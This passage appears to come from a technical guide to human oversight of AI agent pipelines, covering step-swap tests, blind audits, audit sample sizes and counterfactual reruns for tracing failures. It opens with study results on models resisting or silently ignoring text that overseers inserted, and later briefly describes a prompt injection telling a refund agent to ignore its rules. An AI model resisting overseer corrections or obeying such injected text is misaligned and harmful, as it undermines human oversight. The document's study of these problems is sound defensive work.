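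They measured two things. *Detection* meant that the model, when asked afterwards, said that some of its text came from elsewhere. *Resistance* meant that it moved away from the inserted view, whether or not it noticed anything. Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9% and 35% of the insertions, depending on where they were, and never flagged text that was its own. But it often did one without the other:

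| Where the inserted text was | Resisted without detecting | Detected but went along |
|---|---|---|
| In the reasoning | 25% | 11% |
| At the start of the answer | 12% | 28% |
| In an earlier turn | 28% | 4% |

An unfamiliar style mainly made models more likely to detect inserted text, while a conflict with their own preference made them more likely to resist it. In each of the eight models, the odds of resistance were at least six times higher when the inserted text argued against the model's preference than when it argued for it. This is unfortunate for overseers, because replacing a model's output matters most when they disagree with it.

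An overseer can't count on the model to report that it is resisting. In a separate test with 14 models, Wang and colleagues replaced one of the assistant's turns in existing conversations. Several models could identify the replaced turn fairly well when asked, but when told only to continue, they almost never mentioned it, except for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which sometimes did.

Asking the model whether text was inserted also has drawbacks as a check. Warning models that text might be inserted made them detect and resist more of it, but also made them suspect more of their own text. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) uses an even stronger prompt, telling the model there is a 50% chance that researchers wrote the beginning of its answer.

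Small differences in format can also reveal that text was inserted. One testing program added hidden tags to GPT-5.2's messages when it reloaded them, and Claude Opus 4.5 cited the tags as a sign that it had not written the text. Removing the tags changed how often models denied writing the text. A pipeline that stores people's outputs slightly differently from the machine's could cause the same problem.

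The questions about preferences had no right answer, so returning to the original view was not a mistake. The experiments also put text into the model's own turn, and a model may well treat words it has supposedly just written differently from a number in its declared input, so a designer has to test that separately.

### When the person is wrong

A later step should sometimes resist a person's output. Intervention harm assumes that the person's replacement output is correct, but people misread records and make mistakes when tired.

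Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025), in *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained models to decide when to ask a person who might be wrong. For each concept, the model can either predict a value or ask the person. Its training examples include both the true value and a person's answer, so it can learn where people tend to be right. An adjustable penalty discourages it from asking about everything.

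In one picture, grass partly hid a sparrow. The model requested answers about five of the 112 concepts, mostly ones that were hard to see. Some of the answers were wrong, but they still changed the model's prediction from the wrong species to the right one.

Over the whole set of birds, however, models that could ask people about both concepts and species did no better than models that could ask only about species. Pugnana and colleagues simulated people's mistakes based on how certain the original annotators had been. Concept accuracy levelled off at about 95%, and the simulated answers about concepts were not accurate enough to help.

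The method needs records of people's answers to the same questions, together with the correct answers. The refund shop could collect these by having two employees extract the facts of some old orders and a third settle any disagreements. The shop might find that people should take over when a customer's message is unclear, but that the machine copies order numbers more reliably.

A pipeline that compensates for errors also makes it hard to judge the people who work on it. Suppose the amount step, which calculates refunds, still adds 20% because the fact step used to report prices before tax. A careless employee who does the fact step and copies the price before tax gets the correct refund, while a careful colleague who enters the price paid causes an overpayment. If the manager looks only at the refunds, the careless employee will seem better at the job.

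### The swap test

A designer can look for all these problems by replacing steps in past runs and comparing the results. Language models often give different results even when nothing has changed, so the comparison has to allow for this variation.

*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied conversations in which a user reveals a task bit by bit. The researchers replaced one of the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged" and had the model redo the rest of the conversation. For 40 conversations with one model, they also reran the rest with the original reply in place. Compared with these unchanged reruns, 57 of 219 replacements improved the result, 127 made no difference and 35 made it worse.

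These numbers don't predict how a person's output would do, because "Acknowledged" is not a correction. But they show why the unchanged rerun matters. The researchers had picked conversations that went badly, and some would probably have gone better on a second try anyway. In a separate check, they repeated 60 of the replacements with the model's randomness set to zero, and only 43 had the same kind of effect all three times.

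For the refund agent, the test could work like this:

1. Take a random sample of past runs, including successful ones. A test on failures alone would hide most of the harm, because a wrong result has less room to get worse.
2. Have a person do one step from its declared input, and have someone else check the output.
3. Run the later steps several times on the machine's original output, which is a *placebo rerun*.
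4. Run them the same number of times on the person's output.
5. Record whether the result was better, the same or worse than in the placebo reruns.
6. Repeat this for every step, then for sets of steps. If an earlier step has changed, the person has to redo the later ones from their new input.
7. Repeat the test with outputs that employees produced in their usual time and that nobody checked.

The test needs a dummy payment service so that it doesn't pay real customers. Five steps make 31 sets of steps, so the shop can try them all. A longer pipeline has too many to try, but the designer can replace steps in random orders, as Verghese and colleagues did with the birds. Within a step, the designer should also try correcting single fields, because the employee turned a €60 refund into €72 by correcting just one.

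The designer should report how often swapping in a person's output made the result worse, as well as the average change. If swaps improve 20 results and spoil five, they help on average, but someone correcting a live refund can't tell whether her correction will help or do harm. The designer should also be careful with small samples, because even if none of 100 swaps does harm, the true rate of harm could still be about 3%.

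To find ignored outputs, the designer should count only swaps where the person's output differed from the machine's in a way that ought to change the result. If both wrote €60, the refund would be the same whether or not the pipeline used the person's output.

The pattern of failures often suggests a cause:

| What happens | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The result should change but doesn't | A later step has another source for the answer, or resists the new one | Remove the other source, and start a new model call after the swap |
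| One correction does harm, but correcting a related output as well removes it | The two errors had cancelled out | Have people enter both outputs together |
| A correct output does harm even when every earlier output is correct | The next step has adapted to errors or can't handle unusual inputs | Repair or retrain the next step |
| Checked outputs help, but employees' usual outputs don't | People make too many mistakes in the time they have | Allow more time, or hand over only the cases where people do better |

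## Checking a random sample of steps

The swap test shows how a pipeline reacts to a correct output, but the shop also needs to know how often the machine's own outputs are wrong in ordinary use. It can find out with a *spot audit*, in which a person redoes a random sample of steps and someone compares the results. For the refund agent, an audit could work like this:

1. Wait until the runs have finished, then have a program draw steps at random from the log.
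2. Show an employee the declared input exactly as the program saved it, and hide the machine's output and everything after it.
3. Have her enter her own output in the usual form, then lock it.
4. Compare the two outputs.
5. If they differ, ask a colleague who doesn't know which output is the machine's to decide which is right. Both may be acceptable, or neither.
6. Rerun the later steps on the employee's output, with a placebo rerun for comparison and a dummy payment service, to see whether the difference changes the result.

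An audit like this can uncover the refund agent's two tax mistakes, which cancel out. The customer receives the right refund, so he never complains, and a check of final results misses both mistakes.

The sample has to be random because people tend to pick cases that look strange, and the error rate among those cases is a poor guide to the error rate among the rest. For example, *Beyond the Assistant Turn* (2026) used a model to judge whether messages written by other models were genuine replies to a conversation, then had people judge some of the same messages without seeing the model's verdicts. They agreed with the model on 94% of a sample drawn in natural proportions, but on only 87% of a sample that deliberately included hard cases.

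### Why the auditor shouldn't see the machine's answer

Reading an answer and approving it is quicker than working it out, but people who see an answer first miss many of its mistakes. This happened in the 1965 Swedish census, where clerks turned written answers into code numbers and other clerks checked the codes with the first clerk's choice in front of them. *Quality Control of Coding Operations at Statistics Sweden* (Lyberg, 1986) describes how three skilled coders later coded a sample again, each working alone. When the code chosen by the majority of the three was taken as correct, the checkers had reduced the errors in one part of the sample from 19 to 9 on an easy question, a person's relationship to the head of the household, but only from 80 to 53 on a hard one, the industry a person worked in.

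By 1986 Statistics Sweden had mostly switched to having a second clerk code the answer without seeing the first clerk's code. In *Cognitive aspects of dependent verification in survey operations*, Lyberg, Eckman and colleagues (2012) report that checkers who see the first code miss at least half of the errors. They add that redoing the work costs more, is harder to organise and still produces some errors.

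Suggestions from a machine have a similar effect. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports an experiment in which 410 people labelled quotations from community discussions by theme. Five people labelled each quotation, and the majority decided its labels. The labels overlapped with GPT-4's by 40% when people worked alone, and by 81% to 87% when they saw GPT-4's labels first.

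The researchers used both sets of human labels to grade GPT-4. On a common accuracy scale from 0 to 1, it scored 0.47 against the labels from people working alone and 0.79 against the labels from people who had seen its suggestions. A company that audited its model the second way would have recorded a large improvement without changing the model. People who saw the suggestions also took longer, at 66 to 79 seconds per quotation compared with 54 seconds for people working alone, although they also had to rate the suggestions.

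Experts are less easily swayed, but wrong AI advice can still mislead them. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts estimate the share of tumour cells in images, first alone and then two weeks later with an AI's estimate. Wrong advice overturned a previously correct estimate at a rate of about 7%. Time pressure made the resulting errors larger but not more frequent.

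*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, summarises a study of 27 radiologists by Dratsch and colleagues that found a much stronger effect. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when a supposed AI suggested the right category, but only 45.5% when it suggested the wrong one. For inexperienced radiologists, the share fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. These figures don't carry over directly to hospitals, because the first ten suggestions were all correct, which encouraged trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

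Reviewers also miss some kinds of error more often than others. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. People caught 82% of slips such as swapped digits, but only 31% of errors they could recognise only by applying the task's rules. The refund agent's tax mistake is the second kind. A reviewer who sees €50 finds €50 in the order record and moves on, whereas an employee who has to fill in "price paid" must decide which column to read. However, every participant saw a suggested figure, so the experiment doesn't show how many of these mistakes people would have avoided by working alone.

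Beck and colleagues also asked half the participants to type in the right figure whenever they marked one as wrong. This made them mark fewer figures as wrong, probably because accepting a figure had become less work than rejecting it. Overall accuracy did not fall, because they also rejected fewer correct figures. A bonus for the most accurate participants had no consistent effect. In a blind audit, the employee has to enter a value every time, so agreeing with the machine saves her no work.

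*Project Kaleidoscope* (2026) describes a system for evaluating AI applications in which reviewers see a model's suggested label but must choose a label themselves instead of clicking "approve". This stops them from approving without reading, but they still start from the model's answer. Asking reviewers for their own label before showing them the model's is better, as long as they can't change it later. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants gave their own answer before seeing an AI's advice, and some still switched to a wrong one. The rate was 9.0% among the general public and 3.9% among cadets at the US military academy.

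During an audit, people should work without seeing the machine's answers, because the purpose is to measure the machine and its answers could influence the measurement. Outside an audit, a doctor treating a patient should use whatever helps, and the pathology experts did better overall with the AI.

### How many steps to audit

If a share p of a step's outputs are wrong, n random audits will miss all of them with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of drawing at least one wrong output is therefore

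1 − (1 − p)^n,

which reaches 95% when n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). Rounding up, and allowing ten minutes for each audit, gives these numbers:

| Share of outputs that are wrong | Audits for a 95% chance of drawing one | Working time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 5 hours |
| 5% | 59 | 10 hours |
| 2% | 149 | 25 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 50 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 499 hours |

These figures hardly depend on how many refunds the shop handles. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Why Human Audits of AI Decisions Fail* correctly argues that AI increases the number of decisions much faster than companies can add reviewers, so each decision receives less human oversight. But 149 random audits reveal a 2% error rate about as reliably among a million refunds as among ten thousand.

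The shop has to decide whether it wants to know about each step or about the pipeline as a whole. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one error in a step that is wrong 2% of the time, it needs to audit 149 of that step's outputs. For five steps, that is 745 audits, or about 124 hours of work. If it spreads 149 audits across all five steps, and the fact step is wrong 2% of the time while the others make no errors, then 0.4% of all outputs are wrong and the chance of drawing at least one falls to 45%. Auditing all five steps in each of 30 runs doesn't replace 149 separate draws either, because errors often occur together in the same difficult run.

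The table also assumes that the auditor notices every wrong output she draws. If reviewers who see the machine's answer catch 34% of errors, as the Swedish checkers did with industry codes, they need 440 reviews instead of 149 for the same chance of finding one. Finding a single error this way still takes less time overall if each review takes less than about three and a half minutes. But the shop couldn't work out the error rate, because it wouldn't know how many errors the reviewers had missed. It can roughly estimate the rate from blind audits. If three of 149 outputs are wrong, the best estimate is 2%, and the true rate probably lies between 0.4% and 6%.

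#### When the audit finds no errors

A clean audit doesn't prove that the step makes no errors. Drug researchers have the same problem when no patient in a trial has a particular side effect, and they use the *rule of three*. As *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains, if none of n patients has the side effect, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 3/n. The 3 comes from the formula above, where setting (1 − p)^n to 0.05 gives p ≈ −ln 0.05 / n ≈ 2.996/n.

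After 149 audits without an error, the shop can therefore be fairly confident that the error rate is at most 2%, and after 300 that it is at most 1%. For 99% confidence, the 3 in the rule becomes 4.6. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for samples of more than 30 and advises asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects. The same question applies to auditors, because if they would notice only half of the errors, 300 audits that find none support a limit of 2%, not 1%.

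### Rare errors that do great damage

Random audits measure common errors well but often miss individual ones. If the shop audits 1% of its refunds and a single refund is badly wrong, the audit has a 1% chance of including it. With 100 bad refunds, each with an independent 1% chance of selection, the audit catches at least one with probability 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%, but by then the shop has made the mistake 100 times. To have a 95% chance of catching a single bad refund, the shop would have to audit 95% of all refunds.

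An audit can't protect the shop from a single €60,000 refund. For that, the shop needs a limit in the program or a person who enters the amount before the payment goes out.

To catch more of the expensive errors, the shop can audit a step more often when more money is at stake. Suppose it handles 10,000 refunds a month, of which 100 are for more than €500, and has time for 100 audits. A simple random sample would include one large refund on average. If the shop instead audits 50 large refunds and 50 small ones, it has a 50% chance of catching a single bad large refund, but only a 0.5% chance of catching a single bad small one.

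The shop then has to weight the results. Each error found among the large refunds counts as two, because the shop audited half of them, and each error found among the small ones counts as 198, because it audited 50 of 9,900. If the auditors find four errors among the large refunds and one among the small ones, the estimated total is 8 + 198 = 206 errors, or about 2% of all refunds. Dividing five errors by 100 audits without weighting would give 5%. The 2% estimate is very uncertain, since nearly all of it comes from one small refund.

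The shop should sort refunds by the price in the order record, not the amount the machine computed. Otherwise, a mistake that turns €600 into €60 also moves the refund into the group that auditors rarely look at. Small refunds still need some audits, or a new error among them could go unnoticed for months.

### When the auditor and the machine disagree

When the two outputs differ, the machine may be wrong, the auditor may have made a mistake, or the input may allow more than one reading. To find out how much disagreement is normal, the shop can give some of the sampled steps to two employees who work separately.

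Suppose the two employees agree on 90% of steps, while an employee and the machine agree on 85%. The 15% disagreement isn't the machine's failure rate, because replacing the machine with another person would still leave 10% disagreement. Only the remaining five points could reflect a difference between the machine and a person. With 149 comparisons of each kind, a gap that small could easily appear by chance even if the machine were just like another employee. To detect a true five-point gap four times out of five, the shop would need nearly 700 comparisons of each kind, if it used separate samples.

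People disagree more on harder work. The three skilled coders in Sweden all agreed on 1,147 of 1,152 household relationships but on only 475 of 553 industries, or 86%. Lyberg also mentions coders who changed more than 10% of their own codes when given the same material again after a break.

Comparing percentages can also hide serious mistakes, because they count every disagreement equally. The employees might differ over whether a scratched kettle counts as "damaged", while the machine reads the wrong order. Lyberg's analysis graded disagreements by seriousness. A disagreement was "very serious" if all three coders agreed and the clerk's code differed from theirs, and "less serious" if two coders agreed and the clerk's code matched the third's. The shop could likewise start with the steps on which two employees agree and the machine differs.

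Agreement doesn't prove that an answer is right either, because people can make the same mistake. In tests that Lyberg cites, the code chosen by a majority was wrong in 0.7% to 1.8% of cases. The machine may also make the same mistakes as people, especially if the instructions are misleading.

Frequent disagreement between employees often means that the step needs better instructions or more input. When Statistics Sweden looked for the causes of wrong industry codes in its labour force survey, it could attribute only about 24% of the errors entirely to the coder. Most came from the list of codes or the aids for using it. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Statistical Quality Standard C3*, which covers similar work, lists feedback, retraining and updating the coders' reference materials among the ways to correct systematic errors.

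#### Steps with several good answers

Two employees will almost never write the same e-mail to a customer, so comparing the texts word for word is useless. An auditor can instead list in advance what a good e-mail has to contain, such as the item, the amount and when the money will arrive. Someone can then check both e-mails against the list. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026) proposes a similar division of work, in which experts decide what information matters and a model only checks whether the outputs contain it. This saves time, but this check misses false statements about anything that isn't on the list.

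For some steps, the rerun is a better comparison. In the literature review on iron supplements, a nurse's search query may share almost no words with the machine's and still find the same papers. If the later steps reach the same conclusion from both queries in repeated runs, the difference probably doesn't matter for that question. If the conclusion changes, someone has to find out which query missed something.

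### When each expert can judge only part of a task

An audit like this isn't possible if no single person can do the step. For example, a model may have to decide which of four departments' products caused a fault, when each department's engineers know only their own product. An engineer may not be able to name the cause, but she can often rule out her own product.

*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to measure a model's accuracy from experts' yes-or-no answers. For each question with K possible answers, the overseer picks one of K experts at random and asks whether the correct answer belongs to that expert's field. A yes identifies the correct answer, while a no rules out one option and gives what the paper calls a *complementary label*.

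Suppose the model is right about 80 of 100 faults, and for each one a randomly chosen engineer from a department not responsible has ruled out her own product. The model never picks a ruled-out product when it is right. When it is wrong, it has picked one of the three wrong products, so it matches the ruled-out one a third of the time, or in about seven of the 20 cases. The overseer sees only those seven, but can multiply by three to estimate the number of errors. In general, if q is the share of questions on which the model avoids the ruled-out option, its estimated accuracy is

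A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2).

With K = 4 and q = 0.933, this gives 80%.

The overseer learns less from an answer that rules out an option than from one that names the right option, so she needs more answers. To match the precision of n ordinary audits, she needs (1 + (K − 2)/A)n answers that each rule out an option, where K is the number of options and A is the model's accuracy. That is 3.5 times as many with four options and 80% accuracy, and 71 times as many with 16 options and 20% accuracy, so the method suits short lists of options and models that are usually right.

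Yin and colleagues tested the estimate on existing multiple-choice questions. GPT-5-nano answered 92.66% of a set of medical exam questions correctly, and estimates from 300 complementary labels averaged 92.67% over three runs, though a single estimate would typically have been off by two or three points. On a small set of Japanese financial reports from 16 industries, the estimates were so noisy as to be nearly useless. Combining a few ordinary labels with many complementary ones usually gave steadier results than either kind alone. They also used complementary labels to guide programs that design agent workflows automatically, and the resulting workflows beat several designed by hand.

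These tests used simulated experts instead of real specialists. The researchers generated the labels from the known answers, so every simulated expert was right about their own field. A real engineer may be too quick to rule out her own department as the source of a fault, and some faults involve two products. Yin and colleagues mention biased answers and overlapping fields as problems for further work. The method applies to open-ended tasks only if someone can turn them into a choice between fixed options.

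The engineers' answers can show that the model is right 80% of the time, but they don't make the step replaceable. If the model names the wrong product in a live case, the program has to send the case to the other departments in turn until one of them recognises the fault as its own.

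## Finding the cause of a failure by replacing a step and rerunning

Replacing steps and rerunning the pipeline can show which step does the most damage. This may not be the step that is wrong most often, because later steps may make up for its errors, while a rare mistake may ruin every run in which it occurs. Computer-vision researchers used this method years before companies built agents from language models.

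### People inside a person detector

In *Finding the Weakest Link in Person Detectors* (2011), Parikh and Zitnick studied programs that find people in photographs. Their detector had four stages. It extracted simple features such as edges, used them to detect body parts, checked whether the parts were arranged like a person, and removed duplicate detections.

Online workers took over one stage or several neighbouring ones. Four stages allow ten such combinations, and Parikh and Zitnick tested all except duplicate removal alone and feature extraction alone. A person can't do only feature extraction, because nobody can read the features out of her brain and pass them to a program.

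The workers saw roughly the same input the program would have received. To detect body parts, they looked at small patches of the photographs in random order and labelled each one as a head, torso, leg and so on. To judge how the parts were arranged, they saw coloured blobs instead of the photograph, with red for heads and blue for torsos, and decided whether the blobs formed a person.

The researchers scored each combination by average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector finds more people with fewer false alarms. On 100 difficult photographs, the program alone scored about 0.46. Having people detect the parts instead of the program raised the score by up to 0.24, depending on whether people or the program did the other stages. Letting people remove duplicates with the whole picture in view added up to 0.15. Having people judge the arrangement made no consistent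 difference.

Part detection was therefore the weakest link, at least in combination with these other stages. Parikh and Zitnick point out that the arrangement stage could matter more when the part detector is worse, and that their analysis doesn't account for such dependencies.

The form that people fill in can also distort the result. For one photograph, the program couldn't assemble a person from nearly perfect human labels because the form hadn't asked workers to distinguish left arms and legs from right ones. An engineer might have wrongly blamed the arrangement stage.

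People who did the whole job from the original photograph did better than every combination of people and program. This may mean that useful information gets lost between the stages, as in Ng's example of the self-driving car.

### A thousand captions

Nushi and colleagues used the same idea to decide which part of their image-captioning system engineers should improve. Workers rated the captions for 1,000 pictures on a five-point scale, before and after the corrections to each component. A caption counted as satisfactory if a majority gave it a four or five.

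| What people corrected | Satisfactory captions | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.8% | – |
| The list of what is in the picture | 68.0% | 10.2 |
| The candidate captions | 59.3% | 1.5 |
| The choice of the best caption | 73.6% | 15.8 |
| All three | 86.9% | 29.1 |

Better choices helped more than better lists, the opposite of what the system's designers had expected. Correcting and evaluating everything cost $1,850, of which $900 went on the candidate captions, where corrections helped least.

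The three separate gains add up to 27.5 points, close to the joint gain of 29.1. The totals could be close because the components fail almost independently, or because two opposite effects cancel out. The sum of the separate gains counts a caption twice if either of two corrections would fix it, and leaves out a caption that needs both. The close totals therefore aren't enough to assign each component a fixed share of the failures.

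The components depended on one another. For 19.2% of the pictures, most workers found no suitable caption among the system's ten best candidates, so choosing better among those ten could have satisfied people on at most 80.8%. Correcting every component brought the share to 86.9%. The earlier corrections must have produced good captions that were not among the last component's original candidates, and these can't be attributed to any single component.

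All these corrections simulate a perfect component, which engineers can rarely build. Nushi and colleagues suggest inserting only some of the corrections to estimate the effect of a realistic improvement.

### Why reading the log isn't enough

Averages over 1,000 pictures help engineers decide what to improve, but a shop with an angry customer needs to know what went wrong in one run. Usually someone finds out by reading the log. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), three experts read logs of failures from 127 multi-agent systems. They took about 84 hours to label the causes of 184 failures, or nearly half an hour per failure, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

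The experts looked for the *decisive error*, the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. They had to imagine the correction because the procedure didn't include making it and rerunning the system.

Language models did much worse on the same logs. The best method identified the responsible agent 53.5% of the time and the exact step only 14.2% of the time. Later methods have improved on this. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) reports that the best published method identifies the step about 52% of the time on the failures from automatically designed systems.

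They also show that such scores can easily mislead. On three sets of failures by customer-service agents, always choosing the last step as the cause was right 67% to 96% of the time. Most of these agents had given up, and by convention the labels marked the point where they gave up as the cause.

Naagarajan and Streif replayed 596 failures and found that only 66 contained an action that put the goal out of reach. On failures of this kind, the last-step rule did little better than chance. In the other 530, the job was still possible when the agent stopped, so a person could have taken over then and finished it.

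Pakhomov and Nijkamp argued in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (November 2026) that reading a finished transcript can't distinguish a cause of failure from something that merely accompanies it. They give an example from a safety test in which attackers try to trick agents into unsafe actions. In 84.9% of the successful attacks they could classify, the harmful content had arrived in a response from an online service. This doesn't show that service responses are especially dangerous, because 84.6% of the test tasks delivered the content that way. After adjusting for the type of attack and behaviour, they found no clear difference between service responses and local files.

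They want researchers to support such explanations experimentally by restoring the agent to an earlier point, changing only the proposed cause, and letting the agent continue. They would also accept a method that uses fewer resources if its developers had checked it against such experiments.

This seems right for steps that a language model performs, because nobody can reliably work out what a model would have written after a different message. If the amount step is a formula in ordinary code, however, an engineer can work out by hand what it would have done with a different price. Reading the log is still a good way to choose which step to test.

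### Replace, rerun, subtract

A *counterfactual rerun* restores a past run to an earlier point, changes one step and runs the rest again. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, use such reruns to test whether AI models can find and repair the mistakes of other agents:

1. Take a failed run and choose a step.
2. Restore the state just before that step by repeating the recorded actions, and verify that every response matches the original exactly.
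3. Carry out a new action in place of the agent's own.
4. Let the same agent continue to the end without help. Do this five times.
5. Do the same with the agent's original action. These are the placebo reruns.
6. Subtract the success rate of the placebo reruns from the success rate with the new action.

In one of their tests, an agent at a simulated online shop had to compensate a customer for late deliveries. It took 44 steps and failed because its e-mail to the customer was missing or incomplete. Two of the models proposed a different e-mail at step 43. With each of their versions, the agent succeeded in four of five reruns, compared with one of five placebo reruns. The repair score is

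4/5 − 1/5 = 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6,

or 60 percentage points. Without the placebo reruns, each new e-mail would have received credit for the full 80%.

Another model changed the amount of a refund at step 42. All five reruns with that change failed, while three of the five placebo reruns from the same step succeeded, so the diagnosis scored −60 points.

Five reruns of each kind are too few to be sure about one failure. Suppose the new e-mail made no difference and five of the ten reruns were going to succeed anyway. There would be about a 10% chance that at least four of those successes were among the five reruns with the new e-mail. With 20 reruns of each kind and the same success rates, a result this lopsided would happen by chance only about once in 5,500 times. Canale and Soulis could use five because they averaged over many failures.

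#### Repair or luck?

In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated 54 successful runs three times each with the same settings. For 39 of them, at least one repeat failed. So if a developer changes a prompt, reruns a failed task and gets the right answer, the change may not have caused the success.

A rerun can produce the right answer even if the original problem remains. In one task, agents had to work out how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve between 2014 and 2023. They never obtained the weather records they needed, but in a complete rerun they still gave the accepted answer, 30%, while acknowledging that they had relied on general historical patterns.

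Luan and colleagues also compared restarting a task with changing one step. Rerunning the whole task up to three times repaired 6.9% of 536 failures. Intervening once at a suspicious step, with an instruction based on what looked wrong there, repaired 20.2%. Intervening at a random step repaired only 3.7%, so restarting from the middle wasn't enough by itself. The experiment doesn't separate the benefit of choosing the right step from the benefit of the instruction.

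*AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) automates the search for the decisive step. A model is given a failed run and the correct answer. It proposes a small correction to the first step, and the system reruns everything after it. If the run still fails, the model moves on to the next step, until a correction leads to success. The researchers also created failures with a known cause by planting errors in successful runs. They collected more than 2,000 labelled failures in these two ways and used them to train a small model that identifies the decisive step from the log alone.

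A search like this can stop at the wrong step by luck. If the agent has a 10% chance of succeeding on any rerun, whatever the correction, the search has a 65% chance of stopping within the first ten steps. Placebo reruns would expose the problem, but Canale and Soulis found no reports of them for any of the earlier replay methods they reviewed.

### Explaining a failure and preventing it

*ReplayRCA* tested 13 models on 62 failures. The best, Grok 4.7, had an average repair score of 51.3 points, and the worst scored 32.3. No difference between models was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Five of the failures were never repaired by any model.

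The models could change one action but couldn't give the agent advice, because the program deleted any free-text explanation they attached. This resembles a person replacing a step and passing on only its declared output. Canale and Soulis also excluded failures that were mostly bad luck, keeping a failure only if the agent repeated it in most fresh attempts and rarely recovered when restarted.

A model that agreed with the others about which step caused a failure was not necessarily good at repairing it. GPT-6 Astra agreed with the majority of the other models most often, but it ranked eighth in repairs.

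A second test used the same failures to measure how well models could prevent them. A supervising model watched each run and saw every irreversible action, such as a refund or an e-mail, before the agent carried it out. The supervisor could replace one action per run. Canale and Soulis didn't tell it which runs would fail, and they mixed in 25 that would succeed.

GPT-6.1 Sol scored 45.2 points when it examined the 62 failures afterwards but only 30.6 when it supervised them live. It tended to intervene early, and 81% of its interventions on failing runs made the agent look something up instead of correcting the pending action, compared with 41% to 48% for the other supervisors. A lookup may not prevent the failure, because an agent can read the right document and still issue the wrong refund.

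Three other models took both tests, and none did clearly better on one than on the other, so the gap may be specific to GPT-6.1 Sol. One of the two best live supervisors was DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small model with downloadable weights. It had caused 41 of the 62 failures when it ran as the agent with extended reasoning turned off.

Models supplied all the replacements in these tests, so the results don't show how well people would do. The failed runs averaged 66 steps and about 14,000 tokens, or very roughly 10,000 words. A person would need most of an hour to read one and would then have to guess where to intervene.

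If the steps are replaceable, she can do a blind audit of each step in that run, in order, instead of reading the whole log. For the refund agent, this means at most five short jobs, and she can stop as soon as a replacement clearly repairs the result.

Testing people in both roles would also be sensible. An employee who is good at explaining last week's wrong refunds already knows they were wrong. She may be worse at noticing the next wrong refund before the money goes out.

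### Sharing the blame between steps

Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, treats a run as a *structural causal model*, which describes what each part of the run depends on. At step k, the agent is in a state s_k, which includes its instructions and everything that has happened so far. It chooses an action a_k, partly by chance:

a_k ~ π(· | s_k),

where π gives the probability of each possible action. A tool then returns a result, the result becomes part of the next state, and the complete run determines an outcome between 0 and 1.

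An intervention changes one of these parts by hand and lets everything after it run as usual. Shah defines five kinds: having the agent decide again at some step, forcing a particular action, replacing a tool's result, editing the history, and switching to a different model from that point on. A person who replaces a step is forcing an action.

Shah's method finds the cause of a failure by having the agent redo a decision. Every later step then runs again too, so redoing an irrelevant early step can seem to help when the improvement came from rerunning a later, decisive step. The method is therefore to find the latest step at which a new decision still clearly changes the outcome.

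A support agent receives a message telling it to ignore its rules and pay a full refund. It looks up the order, decides to pay, pays, and sends a polite confirmation. The payment follows automatically from the decision, so it isn't the mistake, even though it looks like one. Rerunning the decision may prevent the refund, but rerunning the confirmation can't, because the agent has already paid by then.

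Having the agent decide again doesn't reveal mistakes it makes every time. If the refund agent's fact step always reads the price before tax, it will report €50 on every attempt, and the step will seem to have no effect on the outcome. An employee who enters €60 changes the refund and exposes the mistake. This is a good reason to have people supply at least some of the replacements.

#### When two mistakes cause one failure

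Sometimes a failure needs two mistakes. Suppose the shop adds a check before each payment, and a wrong refund goes out only if the fact step misreads the order and the check misses it. Each of these happens 30% of the time, independently. In one failed run, both happened. The shop can keep one or both steps as they were in that run and have the agent redo the rest:

| Steps kept from the failed run | Chance of a wrong refund |
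|---|---|
| Neither | 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% |
| The fact step | 30% |
| The check | 30% |
| Both | 100% |

If the shop redoes only the fact step, the chance of a wrong refund falls 70 points, from 100% to 30%. Redoing only the check has the same effect. Blaming each step for its 70 points gives a total of 140, although the two mistakes together raised the chance by only 91 points, from 9% to 100%.

*Shapley shares*, which come from game theory, divide the 91 points without counting anything twice. They add the mistakes one at a time, in every possible order, and average what each one contributes. The fact step's mistake adds 21 points if it comes first (from 9% to 30%) and 70 if it comes second (from 30% to 100%). Its share is

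(21 + 70) / 2 = 45.5 points.

The check has the same share, and the two add up to 91.

Shah tested the method on an artificial model of this kind, with a third step that made no difference. The estimated shares were 0.44, 0.45 and about 0, close to the correct 0.455, 0.455 and 0. An artificial model is useful for testing because the right answer is known, but Shah reports no tests on real failures, and the demonstrations use simulated tools.

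Calculating exact shares requires a result for every combination of corrected steps, and each added step doubles the number of combinations. Three components have eight combinations, so researchers would also need the result of correcting each pair of components to divide up the 29.1 points in the captioning system. Five steps have 32 combinations and 20 steps have more than a million, so Shah estimates the shares from a random sample of orders.

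Either a perfect fact step or a perfect check would prevent every wrong refund in this example, so the shop should improve whichever is cheaper to improve, regardless of the shares.

### States that no one can restore

A rerun can help explain the original failure only if it starts from the same situation. In *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories*, Liu and Li (2026) treat counterfactual replay as the strongest evidence of what a step contributed. But they warn that a text log isn't enough to restore hidden internal data, undo irreversible actions or return an outside service to its earlier state.

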